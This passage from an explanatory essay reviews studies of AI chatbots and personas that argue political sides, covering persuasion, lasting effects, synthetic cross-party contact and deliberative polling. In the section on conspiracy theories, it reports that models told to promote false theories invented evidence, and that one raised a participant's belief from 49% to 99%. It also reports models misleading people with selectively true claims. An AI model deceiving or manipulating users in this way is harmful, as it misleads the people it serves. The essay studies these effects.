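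Models told to argue a side moved people's answers by 10.6 percentage points compared with uninstructed models. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and neither did the model that presented both sides. This suggests that personas on a menu would influence people much more than the mild leanings of ordinary chatbots do. A neutral default may leave people's positions unchanged, although the study didn't measure whether they learned anything from the balanced conversation.

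Aldahoul and colleagues also found that people moved about 6 percentage points less when the model argued against their own party. This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that opponents moved the most. Differences in measurement may explain some of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues used a scale of 0 to 100, on which opponents have more room to move than supporters. Aldahoul and colleagues asked only whether people supported or opposed a proposal. If Rosa moves from 7 to 5.5, she has shifted a long way on a scale, but she still supports restriction and would answer a yes-or-no question the same way.

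The studies also differ in whom they count as an opponent. A Republican who favours gun control hears agreement when a model argues for gun control, even though the model is arguing against the Republican Party's position. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted no difference, and their pilot had shown the opposite of their main result, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

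### When people don't know the AI has a side

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot based on GPT-3.5, without telling them which kind they had. This is more like silent personalization than a menu, except that the chatbot's slant often opposed the user's politics.

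In one task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

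The other task used obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. Chatbots with opposing politics moved participants' opinions in three of four comparisons. The exception was Republicans using the liberal chatbot on subjects that liberals usually favour. The neutral chatbot already moved people to the left on these subjects, so the liberal one had little further effect. Four in five participants began by asking for an explanation of the subject. People who know that little about a subject have no settled opinion to defend, so a persona's slant may shape their first impression.

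Participants who recognised the chatbot's bias shifted their views just as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. But the researchers didn't control who noticed the bias, and people may be more likely to spot it when the chatbot pushes hard, which would hide any protection from noticing it.

### How long the changes last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If the same were true of Rosa, a drop from 7 to 5.5 would leave her at about 6.4 a month later.

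The evidence from the American election is weaker. Lin and colleagues found that people who had moved further during the conversation were still further from their starting point more than a month later, with about a third of the original change remaining. This method is indirect because it tracks individuals' changes instead of comparing the two groups who heard opposite AIs. When the researchers compared the groups directly, the difference between them was about a quarter of the original 2.9 points. That is roughly 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from no difference in a sample of that size.

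One possible reason the effects on conspiracy beliefs lasted so much longer is that the AI in the 2024 experiment gave people a reason to think a particular claim false, and nothing in the next two months gave them a reason to change their minds back. Voters in an election, however, hear new arguments from their own side every day. A user of a viewpoint menu is probably more like the voter, especially if she returns to her like-minded persona the next morning, but she could also reopen the opposing persona whenever the subject came up. Each trial tested only one session or a few, so the trials didn't measure whether the effects would accumulate over repeated visits.

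### Facts, true and false

AI seems to persuade people mostly through facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions for persuading people, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and asking about their experiences. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight approaches, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. So an opposing persona wouldn't need to know much about Rosa to persuade her, as long as it made plenty of checkable claims.

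Models also made more mistakes when they used more facts. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. But when GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't appear to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

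Lin and colleagues instructed their AIs to stick to facts, but in all three countries they studied, the AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. If the same happened on a menu, a progressive who opened the conservative persona would hear more inaccurate claims than a conservative who opened the progressive one. The progressive might believe them, or might notice one and decide that conservatives have no better argument.

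*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that bear on how much damage an inaccurate persona could do. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, almost always a false one, and an AI then argued for or against it. In some experiments the AI was allowed to lie, and in one it was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

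| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

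The changes are in points on a 100-point scale. In the first two rows, the AI was about as good at spreading a false belief as at removing one. GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

One participant thought it 49% likely that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the idea with invented evidence, the rating rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. This case was extreme, but the pattern was general. In the first experiment, people believed the theory less after the correction than they had at the start.

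People didn't seem to notice anything wrong with the AI that promoted the theory. In the first experiment, they rated it more informative and less adversarial than the debunking AI, and about equally unbiased. But the debunking AI was more likely to shift someone's belief by 40 points or more (16% of the people it talked to, compared with 7% for the promoting AI).

Gemini told more lies than Claude and persuaded people less, which agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that making things up adds little to persuasion. Yet telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This is probably because the amount of real evidence differs by topic. A model arguing for or against a tax rise can find real evidence for its side, so it gains little by lying. There is much less real evidence that the moon landing was faked, so a truthful model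 soon runs out. In about 15% of conversations, the truthful model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it.

Accuracy doesn't fully protect people from being misled, though. Some conversations persuaded people of a false theory using mostly true statements, by stressing suspicious details and leaving out context. A persona that reports only the evidence for its own side works in much the same way, and someone fact-checking each line of its answer might find no errors.

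### Newspapers, tweets and television from the other side

None of these AI trials found a backfire effect on average. But the AIs were polite, answered each person individually and mostly stuck to the subject. Experiments with opposing media show what can happen when people hear the other side but it isn't responding to them personally.

Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to follow, for a month, an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. The study began with 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, though that change could be due to chance.

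The Twitter study is the best-known evidence of backfire, and it suggests that badly written personas could backfire too. Politicians on Twitter mostly write for their own supporters, often by mocking the other side. A progressive persona that sounded like a progressive politician's feed might push Rosa further toward restriction. One that calmly explained what progressives believe about the medical evidence would be more like the AIs that changed people's views. The Twitter study didn't compare styles, so style is only a plausible explanation for why its results differed from those of the AI studies.

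*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) found no backfire effect when more than 37,000 American Facebook users were offered subscriptions to randomly assigned liberal or conservative news outlets. People offered outlets from the other side read more news from that side and became less hostile toward the opposing party. Their political opinions didn't measurably change.

In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week during September 2020. The paid viewers learned about things that CNN had covered and Fox had mostly ignored, including the long-term effects of Covid-19. Some of their policy views also changed. For example, they became more supportive of voting by mail. They also became more doubtful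 that Fox would report it if Donald Trump did something bad.

That last result is encouraging for menus. The progressive persona's answer could show Rosa what the conservative persona left out, and she might then trust the conservative persona a little less on other subjects.

But most of the Fox viewers went back to Fox when the payments ended, and the effects largely faded. They could always have watched the opposing channel, but they had to be paid $15 an hour to do it. A menu would also make opposing views available, but without paying anyone to read them.

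Opposing media had different effects on opinions in these three studies. It moved some Republicans further from the opposing view, left Facebook users' opinions unchanged, and moved Fox viewers closer to the opposing view. The amount and kind of exposure probably matter. A Fox viewer who watched CNN for hours heard whole stories with evidence, while a Twitter user saw a stream of one-line attacks and slogans. An AI persona could give either kind of answer, a full account with evidence or a few slogans and attacks.

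### Whether people discount a slant they know about

A label that warns users about an AI's slant can also make them reject good information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

One experiment involved 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, spent three rounds trying to persuade each person of the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward the opposing political party's sources. Others read the same thing, along with details that tied OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and a photograph of him with Donald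 Trump or Nancy Pelosi. A third group read only that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction.

Among people who read no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among those who read the shorter party warning and by 0.86 among those who also saw the photograph, 28% less than with no warning. The general warning had no effect, so the reduction in persuasion came from telling people that the AI was on the other side. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34% abandoned it completely with no warning, compared with 22% after the strongest warning.

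The warned participants wrote more and argued more. Because the AI was giving them the mainstream view of economists, the warning left them more mistaken than they would otherwise have been, though arguing more might be healthy if an AI were misleading them. They were also less willing to use an AI again to challenge their opinions. If labels on a menu had the same effect, they might discourage people from returning to the opposing persona.

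A brand name can do something similar. In another part of their research on Grok and Perplexity, Renault and colleagues showed people the bots' fact-checks and told some of them which bot had written each one. Responses split by party when people knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity, which has less of a political reputation. A persona called "conservative" also has a political reputation, because of its name.

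Still, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained under the strongest warning. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it persuaded many of them anyway, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on Lin and colleagues' study. The fact-checking bots in the study by He and colleagues listed sources that made their politics fairly obvious, yet they corrected people on the other side almost as well as people on their own.

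A persona's label might not work like these warnings. The warnings were about a possible hidden bias in a supposedly neutral chatbot. People may react more calmly to a persona whose bias is disclosed, or even respect the openness. Or they may react worse, because the label makes it certain that the AI leans the other way.

Suppose a label reduced persuasion by 28%, as the strongest warning did. Hackenburg and colleagues' AIs moved people who disagreed with them by about 15 points, which would fall to about 11 with a label. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, which would fall to between 8 and 9. The label would therefore remove about a quarter of a persona's influence, whether or not the persona was honest. If most personas are honest, that would do more harm than good, and if most aren't, it would still give users little protection.

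An instruction to be truthful seems much better at reducing false persuasion while preserving accurate persuasion. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, it cut the effect of promoting false theories from 12 points to under 5, but the effect of debunking only from 13 points to 11. The same instruction would let a persona stop defending its side when it had no more facts to support it, as GPT-4o sometimes did. A developer who wants to protect users from a persona without making the other side easier to dismiss should therefore work on the persona's accuracy first.

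## AI personas as stand-ins for the other side

A user may open an opposing persona only to understand the other side. If Rosa wants to know why progressives oppose restricting gender-affirming care, the persona has worked once she can give their reasons correctly, even if her own view stays at 7 out of 10. Unlike the AI in the persuasion trials, which didn't need to resemble anyone, this persona needs to resemble progressives closely, because Rosa will take its answers as what progressives think.

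Understanding opponents involves both perspective-taking, or trying to see a question as they do, and accurate knowledge of what they believe and why. Rosa could try hard to imagine a progressive's point of view and get it wrong, while a campaign strategist could know exactly what progressives believe without ever feeling its appeal.

One test of how accurately someone knows a view is whether they can state it well enough to pass as one of its holders. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this "ideological Turing test" in 2011 while arguing with fellow economist Paul Krugman, and named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. In Caplan's version, quoted in Noahpinion's *against ideological turing test* (2014), he would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal.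 Krugman would face the same test among libertarians.

A developer could put a progressive persona through this test with progressives as judges. The judges might recognise an AI by its prose, so short written answers would be fairer. A persona that passed would be giving reasons that progressives accept as their own. But its position might still be unusual, because people keen enough to judge such a test may be more radical than the average progressive.

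### The Synthetic Contact experiments

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can stand in for a member of the opposing party, using five experiments with 3,960 Democrats and Republicans. In the table, "opposing bot" means a chatbot instructed to represent the other party, and "warmth" is how people feel about that party's members, rated from 0 to 100.

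| Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 608, both parties | Three minutes with an opposing bot or a human opponent, on immigration | To avoid the conversation, people would on average accept 5.1 minutes of writing about their own death (bot) or 9.7 minutes (human) |
| 500, both parties | Before and after ten minutes with an opposing bot, on the environment | Beliefs about the other party became more accurate, and warmth rose 4.3 points |
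| 679 Democrats | Ten minutes with a Republican bot, a bot debating cats versus dogs, or the game Space Invaders | Warmth was 29.2 after the Republican bot, 17.0 after the pet debate and 17.1 after the game |
| 1,069, both parties | Five minutes with an opposing bot on immigration, or the pet debate | 67% then chose to talk to a real opponent instead of writing about death, compared with 61% after the pet debate |
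| 1,104 Democrats | Five minutes with a Republican bot on the environment, or the pet debate | Warmth was 9.8 points higher straight afterwards and 1.0 point higher a week later |

The averages in the first experiment make the typical person's preference for a bot look stronger than it was. The median was 3.0 minutes for the bot and 3.4 for the human, so most people saw little difference, while a minority strongly wanted to avoid a human opponent. That minority may benefit most from a menu, since they are unlikely to hear the other side in person.

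The researchers found an immediate gain in warmth every time they measured it, ranging from about 4 to 12 points. After a week, the difference had shrunk to one point, which could easily be due to chance. A second analysis, better suited to data in which many people give ratings near zero, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. When the researchers added a follow-up of the 679 Democrats, they again found a small lasting effect, mostly among the more extreme partisans.

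Lira Luttges and colleagues think the bots worked mainly by giving people information that contradicted their stereotypes. An AI grader judged that 46% of the opposing bots' messages did this, compared with almost none of the messages about cats and dogs. This comparison is weak evidence, because a conversation about pets has little reason to bring up either party. The 500-person experiment provides better evidence, since Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer toward Republicans. Republicans showed no such link, so something else probably explains why they warmed to Democrats.

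### How an exaggerated persona can still correct people

In the 500-person experiment, participants rated their agreement with six statements about buying and living green on a scale from 1 to 5, and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Republicans averaged 3.73, which is mild agreement, but Democrats guessed 2.16, which is disagreement. Republicans guessed much more accurately, estimating 3.96 for Democrats, whose true average was 4.15.

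The researchers then put the same statements to the bots. The Republican bot scored 3.08 and the Democratic bot 4.58, so both were more extreme than the people they represented. Whether such a bot helps depends on where the user starts and how far they move toward the bot's position. The table shows how far the user's guess would be from the truth if they moved halfway or all the way.

| User | Starting guess | Error at start | Error after moving halfway | Error after moving all the way |
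|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat with the average guess about Republicans | 2.16 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Republican with the average guess about Democrats | 3.96 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Imagined Republican who slightly exaggerates | 4.30 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The Democrat gets closer to the truth with every step toward the bot's position, because her stereotype is more extreme than the bot. The Republican with the average guess also gets closer at first, since the truth lies between his guess and the bot's position, but he ends up further from the truth than he started if he moves more than about 60% of the way to the bot's position. The third user starts between the truth and the bot's position, so every step takes him further from the truth.

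In the experiment, the average Democrat's error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 and the average Republican's from 0.70 to 0.54. These errors are larger than those in the table because they average the size of each person's mistake, so guesses that were too high don't cancel out guesses that were too low. Measured this way, the Democratic bot's error of 0.43 was smaller than the average Republican's, which helps explain why Republicans also improved. Still, the bot could have misled people whose guesses were already nearly right.

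The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. The bots may also have been milder in conversation than in their survey answers. In one published excerpt, the Republican bot said it wanted to protect the environment while balancing this with growth and jobs, which doesn't sound much more extreme than the average Republican in the study.

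A menu makes exaggeration a bigger problem for users who open personas on both sides. The real gap between the parties on these statements was 0.42 points, but the two bots were 1.49 points apart, more than three times as far. Democrats would still get a more accurate picture, because their guess about Republicans implied a gap of about 2 points. Republicans' guess implied a gap of only 0.23, so the two bots together could leave them with a much more exaggerated picture than before.

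### Human opponents and other AI trials

Conversations between real opponents can produce similar gains, at least when they avoid politics. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls that typically lasted about 12 minutes. In the first experiment, 478 people discussed their idea of a perfect day. Those who were told their partner supported the other party became 9 points warmer toward its voters than those who weren't told, but the difference had disappeared three months later.

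The second experiment, with 338 people, added political conversations. Talking about a perfect day again increased warmth, but talking about why people liked their own party or disliked the other had no significant effect. People who explained what they liked about their own party also felt less listened to.

The Synthetic Contact bots did talk about politics, and people still became warmer toward the other party. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that disagreement is easier to take in when nobody is there to judge you. But the tasks also differed, because Santoro and Broockman asked both partners to explain their loyalties, whereas people who talked to a bot were told to find out how the other party thinks. Curiosity might help just as much with a human partner. Researchers could test this by giving the same task to people talking to humans and people talking to bots.

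Conversations with people are also harder to arrange than conversations with an AI persona, which is available whenever the user wants it. Santoro and Broockman invited 4,506 people to their first experiment, and only 478 managed to start a conversation.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a bot's party matters more than its opinion. 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with a bot that represented either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured how much warmer people felt toward their own party than toward the other, and compared each group with those who had talked to an agreeing bot from their own party.

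An opponent who agreed reduced this difference in warmth by 5.3 points, mainly by making people warmer toward the other party. An ally who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making people cooler toward their own. An opponent who disagreed, the closest match to an ordinary opposing persona, reduced it by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared among people who had correctly identified the bot's stance. People's own positions didn't measurably change. Nearly all the effects were gone at a follow-up at least four weeks later.

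The agreeing opponent also made people think the other party was about 11 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale. Their new estimate wasn't necessarily more accurate, because the researchers had told the bot to agree regardless of what most of its party believed. Participants saw the bots with unexpected views as less representative of their parties. A persona could honestly offer some of the same surprise by mentioning how many people on its side disagree with it.

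People rated the disagreeing opponent 0.7 points less enjoyable than the agreeing ally on a five-point scale. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people likewise trusted an opposing chatbot less than the other two types, but it changed their opinions more.

A user could make the other side's case herself instead of asking an AI for it. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a study of 527 Americans. Some defended their own view while GPT-5.1 argued against it. Others argued against their own view while the AI defended it. A group of 58 wrote essays alone, either for or against their own view.

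People who heard the AI argue for the other side reported understanding that side's perspective better than people who wrote an essay defending their own view. But people who argued for the other side to the AI reported understanding its perspective less well than people who did so in an essay. Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing an eloquent AI defend people's real opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it. Two weeks later, people who had argued against their own view reported a slightly greater general tendency to take other people's perspectives, but the researchers treat this result as tentative. The comparisons with essay writers are also uncertain because there were so few of them.

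These were self-ratings, so they can't show whether anyone's picture of the other side became more accurate. But they suggest that Rosa would initially do better to question the progressive persona than to practise arguing the progressive case against the conservative persona.

### Who should write the personas

Hall suggested that companies, political groups or third parties could write the personas. For a user trying to understand opponents, the main concern is whether the writer portrays them accurately or caricatures them.

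A company could tell a model only which side to represent. The instructions for the first Synthetic Contact bots did little more than this, describing an American consumer who identified with one party and talked like a normal person. The model has to fill in the rest, and it may exaggerate. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked several older models to place the US parties on scales for issues such as health insurance. The models often exaggerated the positions that the parties' supporters gave for themselves, and did so more than people making the same guesses. Warning the models about stereotyping reduced the exaggeration but didn't eliminate it.

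Giving AI personas more detail doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from real people's answers to a 2020 election survey, then asked the personas how warmly they felt toward each party. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing statements about whom the persona loved or hated brought the gap back to the survey's level, but Democratic and Republican personas still described each other's parties almost uniformly as hypocritical, selfish and mean. This eased only when the researchers also removed the statement of party identity.

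Their explanation is that a survey records what people think but not how much they care, while a model may treat every line of a persona as an instruction. Telling the personas that they loved or hated soccer didn't make them less partisan. A persona built from politicians' speeches might have the same problem, because politicians talk about politics far more than their voters do.

Caricature can affect style as well as opinions. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), a DeepSeek model imitating political social media users produced the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. Simulated partisans are also more polarized than real ones and vary less within each party, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026).

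Personas can also be wrong about how their side would react. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used AI to replace emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news outlet. With all six models tested, simulated conservatives responded better to the new headlines, but real conservatives didn't. When the researchers reframed headlines more thoroughly, three models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. Rosa should therefore be cautious about asking a progressive persona which of her arguments would persuade progressives.

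Political groups know their own side's reasons and might do well on Caplan's test. But they also want to win people over, and their staff may not be typical of their supporters. The later Synthetic Contact bots show how the writer of a persona can make its side more appealing. Their instructions were to recognise what was reasonable in the other side's view, admit their own side's mistakes, and be warm and self-deprecating. Many real partisans don't talk like this. Synthetic Contact used these instructions in its last two experiments but measured the accuracy of people's beliefs only with the earlier, plainer bots, so we don't know whether the more likeable bots also made those beliefs more accurate.

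Third parties have less reason to flatter a side, but they may not understand it. If a marketplace ranked personas by popularity, a conservative persona used mostly by progressives might rank highly because it is easy to argue with, even if it represents conservatives poorly.

Other people need to be able to check the personas, whoever writes them. Michailidis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their personas' exact instructions, try different wordings and compare the results with several findings about real people. Companies could do the same. Lira Luttges and colleagues expect bots calibrated against survey data to correct misperceptions better than theirs did. A political group could supply a persona's arguments, and an independent organisation could check the persona's positions against surveys and ask people on that side to judge its reasons.

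The author also has to decide whether the persona should make the best case for an outlook or represent the people who hold it. A progressive persona that makes the best case can sound like a well-read advocate, and Caplan's test would suit it. One that represents progressives should reflect their doubts and disagreements, and the fact that some of them hardly think about the issue. Surveys are a better test for that kind. Rosa should be able to see from the label which kind she has opened.

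## What deliberative polls show about hearing several sides

Everyone in a deliberative poll hears several sides of a question, as does a menu user who opens more than one persona. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had good information and time to consider it. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, ordinary polls capture only "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines".

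A deliberative poll usually works like this:

1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public and survey them before they see any material.
2. An advisory committee with differing politics checks a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The organisers assign participants at random to small groups. Moderators, who have learned to keep their own opinions to themselves, take each group through the arguments on both sides.
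4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants take the survey again, in private.
6. Where possible, a control group takes both surveys without seeing the briefing or joining the discussions.

Nobody asks the groups to vote or reach agreement, so the organisers can see how each person's view has changed.

### America in One Room

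In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States came to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend event called America in One Room, and all but three stayed to the end. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event. Participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people took the same surveys.

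The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On these, at least 15% of one party started at one end of the scale, at least 15% of the other party started at the opposite end, and most other members leaned toward their party's end. The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant compared with the control group on 20, including one where both parties ended up on the same side. The average gap across all 26 fell from 3.9 points to 3.0.

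| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
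| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The gap between the parties sometimes narrowed without both sides becoming more moderate. Democrats became more opposed to a proposal to admit fewer refugees, and the gap shrank only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. Under the definition of entrenching used for menus, the average Democrat became more extreme on that proposal.

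People who started at 0 and people who started at 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this would have happened anyway, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inward, but the change was larger than in the control group on every proposal.

Fishkin and colleagues think partisans moved because they had formed their views from one side's arguments and had never seriously considered the other's. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals, which fits this explanation. But the parties also had less distance to close on those proposals.

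Participants also became less hostile to the other party. Democrats' warmth toward Republicans, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' warmth toward Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. The control group's ratings barely changed. People with the most extreme views warmed the most. Among the 38 Democrats who had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the polarized proposals, average warmth toward Republicans rose from 8 to 24. These gains are only a little larger than the best immediate results from the Synthetic Contact bots, which took minutes instead of a weekend.

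### Whether the changes last, and who takes part

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again ten months later. Participants' policy views had moved a long way back toward where they started, and the comparison with the control group no longer showed a clear effect.

The organisers reply that this doesn't matter for a public consultation. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and they expect participants to go home to their usual friends and news. That is a reasonable answer for a government seeking advice, but it's less useful to someone defending a viewpoint menu, which is supposed to help its user.

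They also found lasting effects. Participants followed the 2020 presidential campaign more closely than the control group did, were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing, and knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 in the control group.

The difference in voting intentions is harder to interpret. The researchers estimate that the weekend's overall shift to the left on policy raised a participant's chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, too little to explain the 24-point difference in his lead. They tried to rule out other explanations, such as different kinds of people dropping out of each group, but most of the difference remains unexplained.

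Participants may also have been unusual to begin with. People willing to travel to Dallas to discuss policy with strangers may be more open-minded than those who aren't. The organisers reply that, before the event, participants and the control group gave almost identical answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were thinking clearly. The two groups also did about equally well on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. This is reassuring, but survey answers are only a rough measure of how someone will behave among people who disagree with them.

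Users who would willingly open several personas from a menu may resemble people who would willingly go to Dallas for the poll. The poll's results could therefore be a fair guide to how hearing several sides might affect those users, but they are a poor guide to what would happen to everyone else.

### Groups that hear only their own side

Discussion can also push people toward extremes. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people in Colorado. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three subjects, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

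Members also came to agree more with one another. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a later account of the experiment, reports that this happened even in anonymous statements of opinion, so members weren't just saying what others in their group wanted to hear.

Fishkin and colleagues discuss Cass Sunstein's two explanations for this kind of shift. First, a like-minded group supplies many arguments for its own side and few against it. Second, people compare themselves with their friends and allies and feel pressure to keep up. The organisers of America in One Room say their design weakens both effects, because the briefing and experts supply arguments for each side and nobody has to reveal a final opinion.

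Like a group of like-minded neighbours, a like-minded persona mostly offers arguments for one side. It perhaps does so more reliably, since even in Boulder someone might raise a doubt. But when Rosa is alone with a chatbot, she has no group whose views she might try to match. This may be one reason why agreement from chatbots has had fairly small effects on political views.

The Dallas and Colorado events differed in their subjects, their size and how the organisers ran them, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to who people talked with. But the Colorado result shows that discussion alone isn't enough to make people more moderate. Rosa could discuss her view at length with an engaging, thoughtful persona and still end up more extreme than she started.

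### The Habermas Machine

In these events, people met and talked. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether an AI could relay views between people who never spoke to each other. They called the system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

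The experiments took place in the United Kingdom, usually with groups of five people. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. Members ranked those drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised statements for them to rank.

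People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, though they could earn a generous bonus for writing a statement the group preferred. Groups also became less divided, and in one set of experiments the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

To test whether reading other opinions was enough to change people's views, the researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions, with no group statement. These groups did not become less divided. In rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, views converged about as much as they did with the AI, so the benefit probably came from mediation rather than anything specific to the AI.

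This counts against the idea that a menu broadens people's views just by offering rival opinions. Someone who reads a conservative persona and then a progressive one must reconcile two separate opinions, much like the people who read each other's paragraphs. The comparison isn't exact, because those paragraphs averaged only 65 words, and a persona could give a much fuller argument. The experiment also measured which side people took, so it may have missed improvements in how well they understood each other.

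Still, a developer could borrow from the Habermas Machine. After Rosa has read both personas, the chatbot could offer a short statement of where they agree and disagree, and let her criticise it. This would respond to her own objections, unlike an ordinary neutral answer.

Agreement isn't always a good sign, though. Researchers saw it as a warning when members of the Colorado groups came to agree with one another. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, support grew more often for the majority's position (in about 30% of rounds) than for the minority's (20–26%). The system represented minority opinions fairly, giving them a weight of 36% in its revised statements when the minority made up 29% of the group. But it didn't check facts, so if everyone in a group had the same facts wrong, it could help them agree on a mistake.

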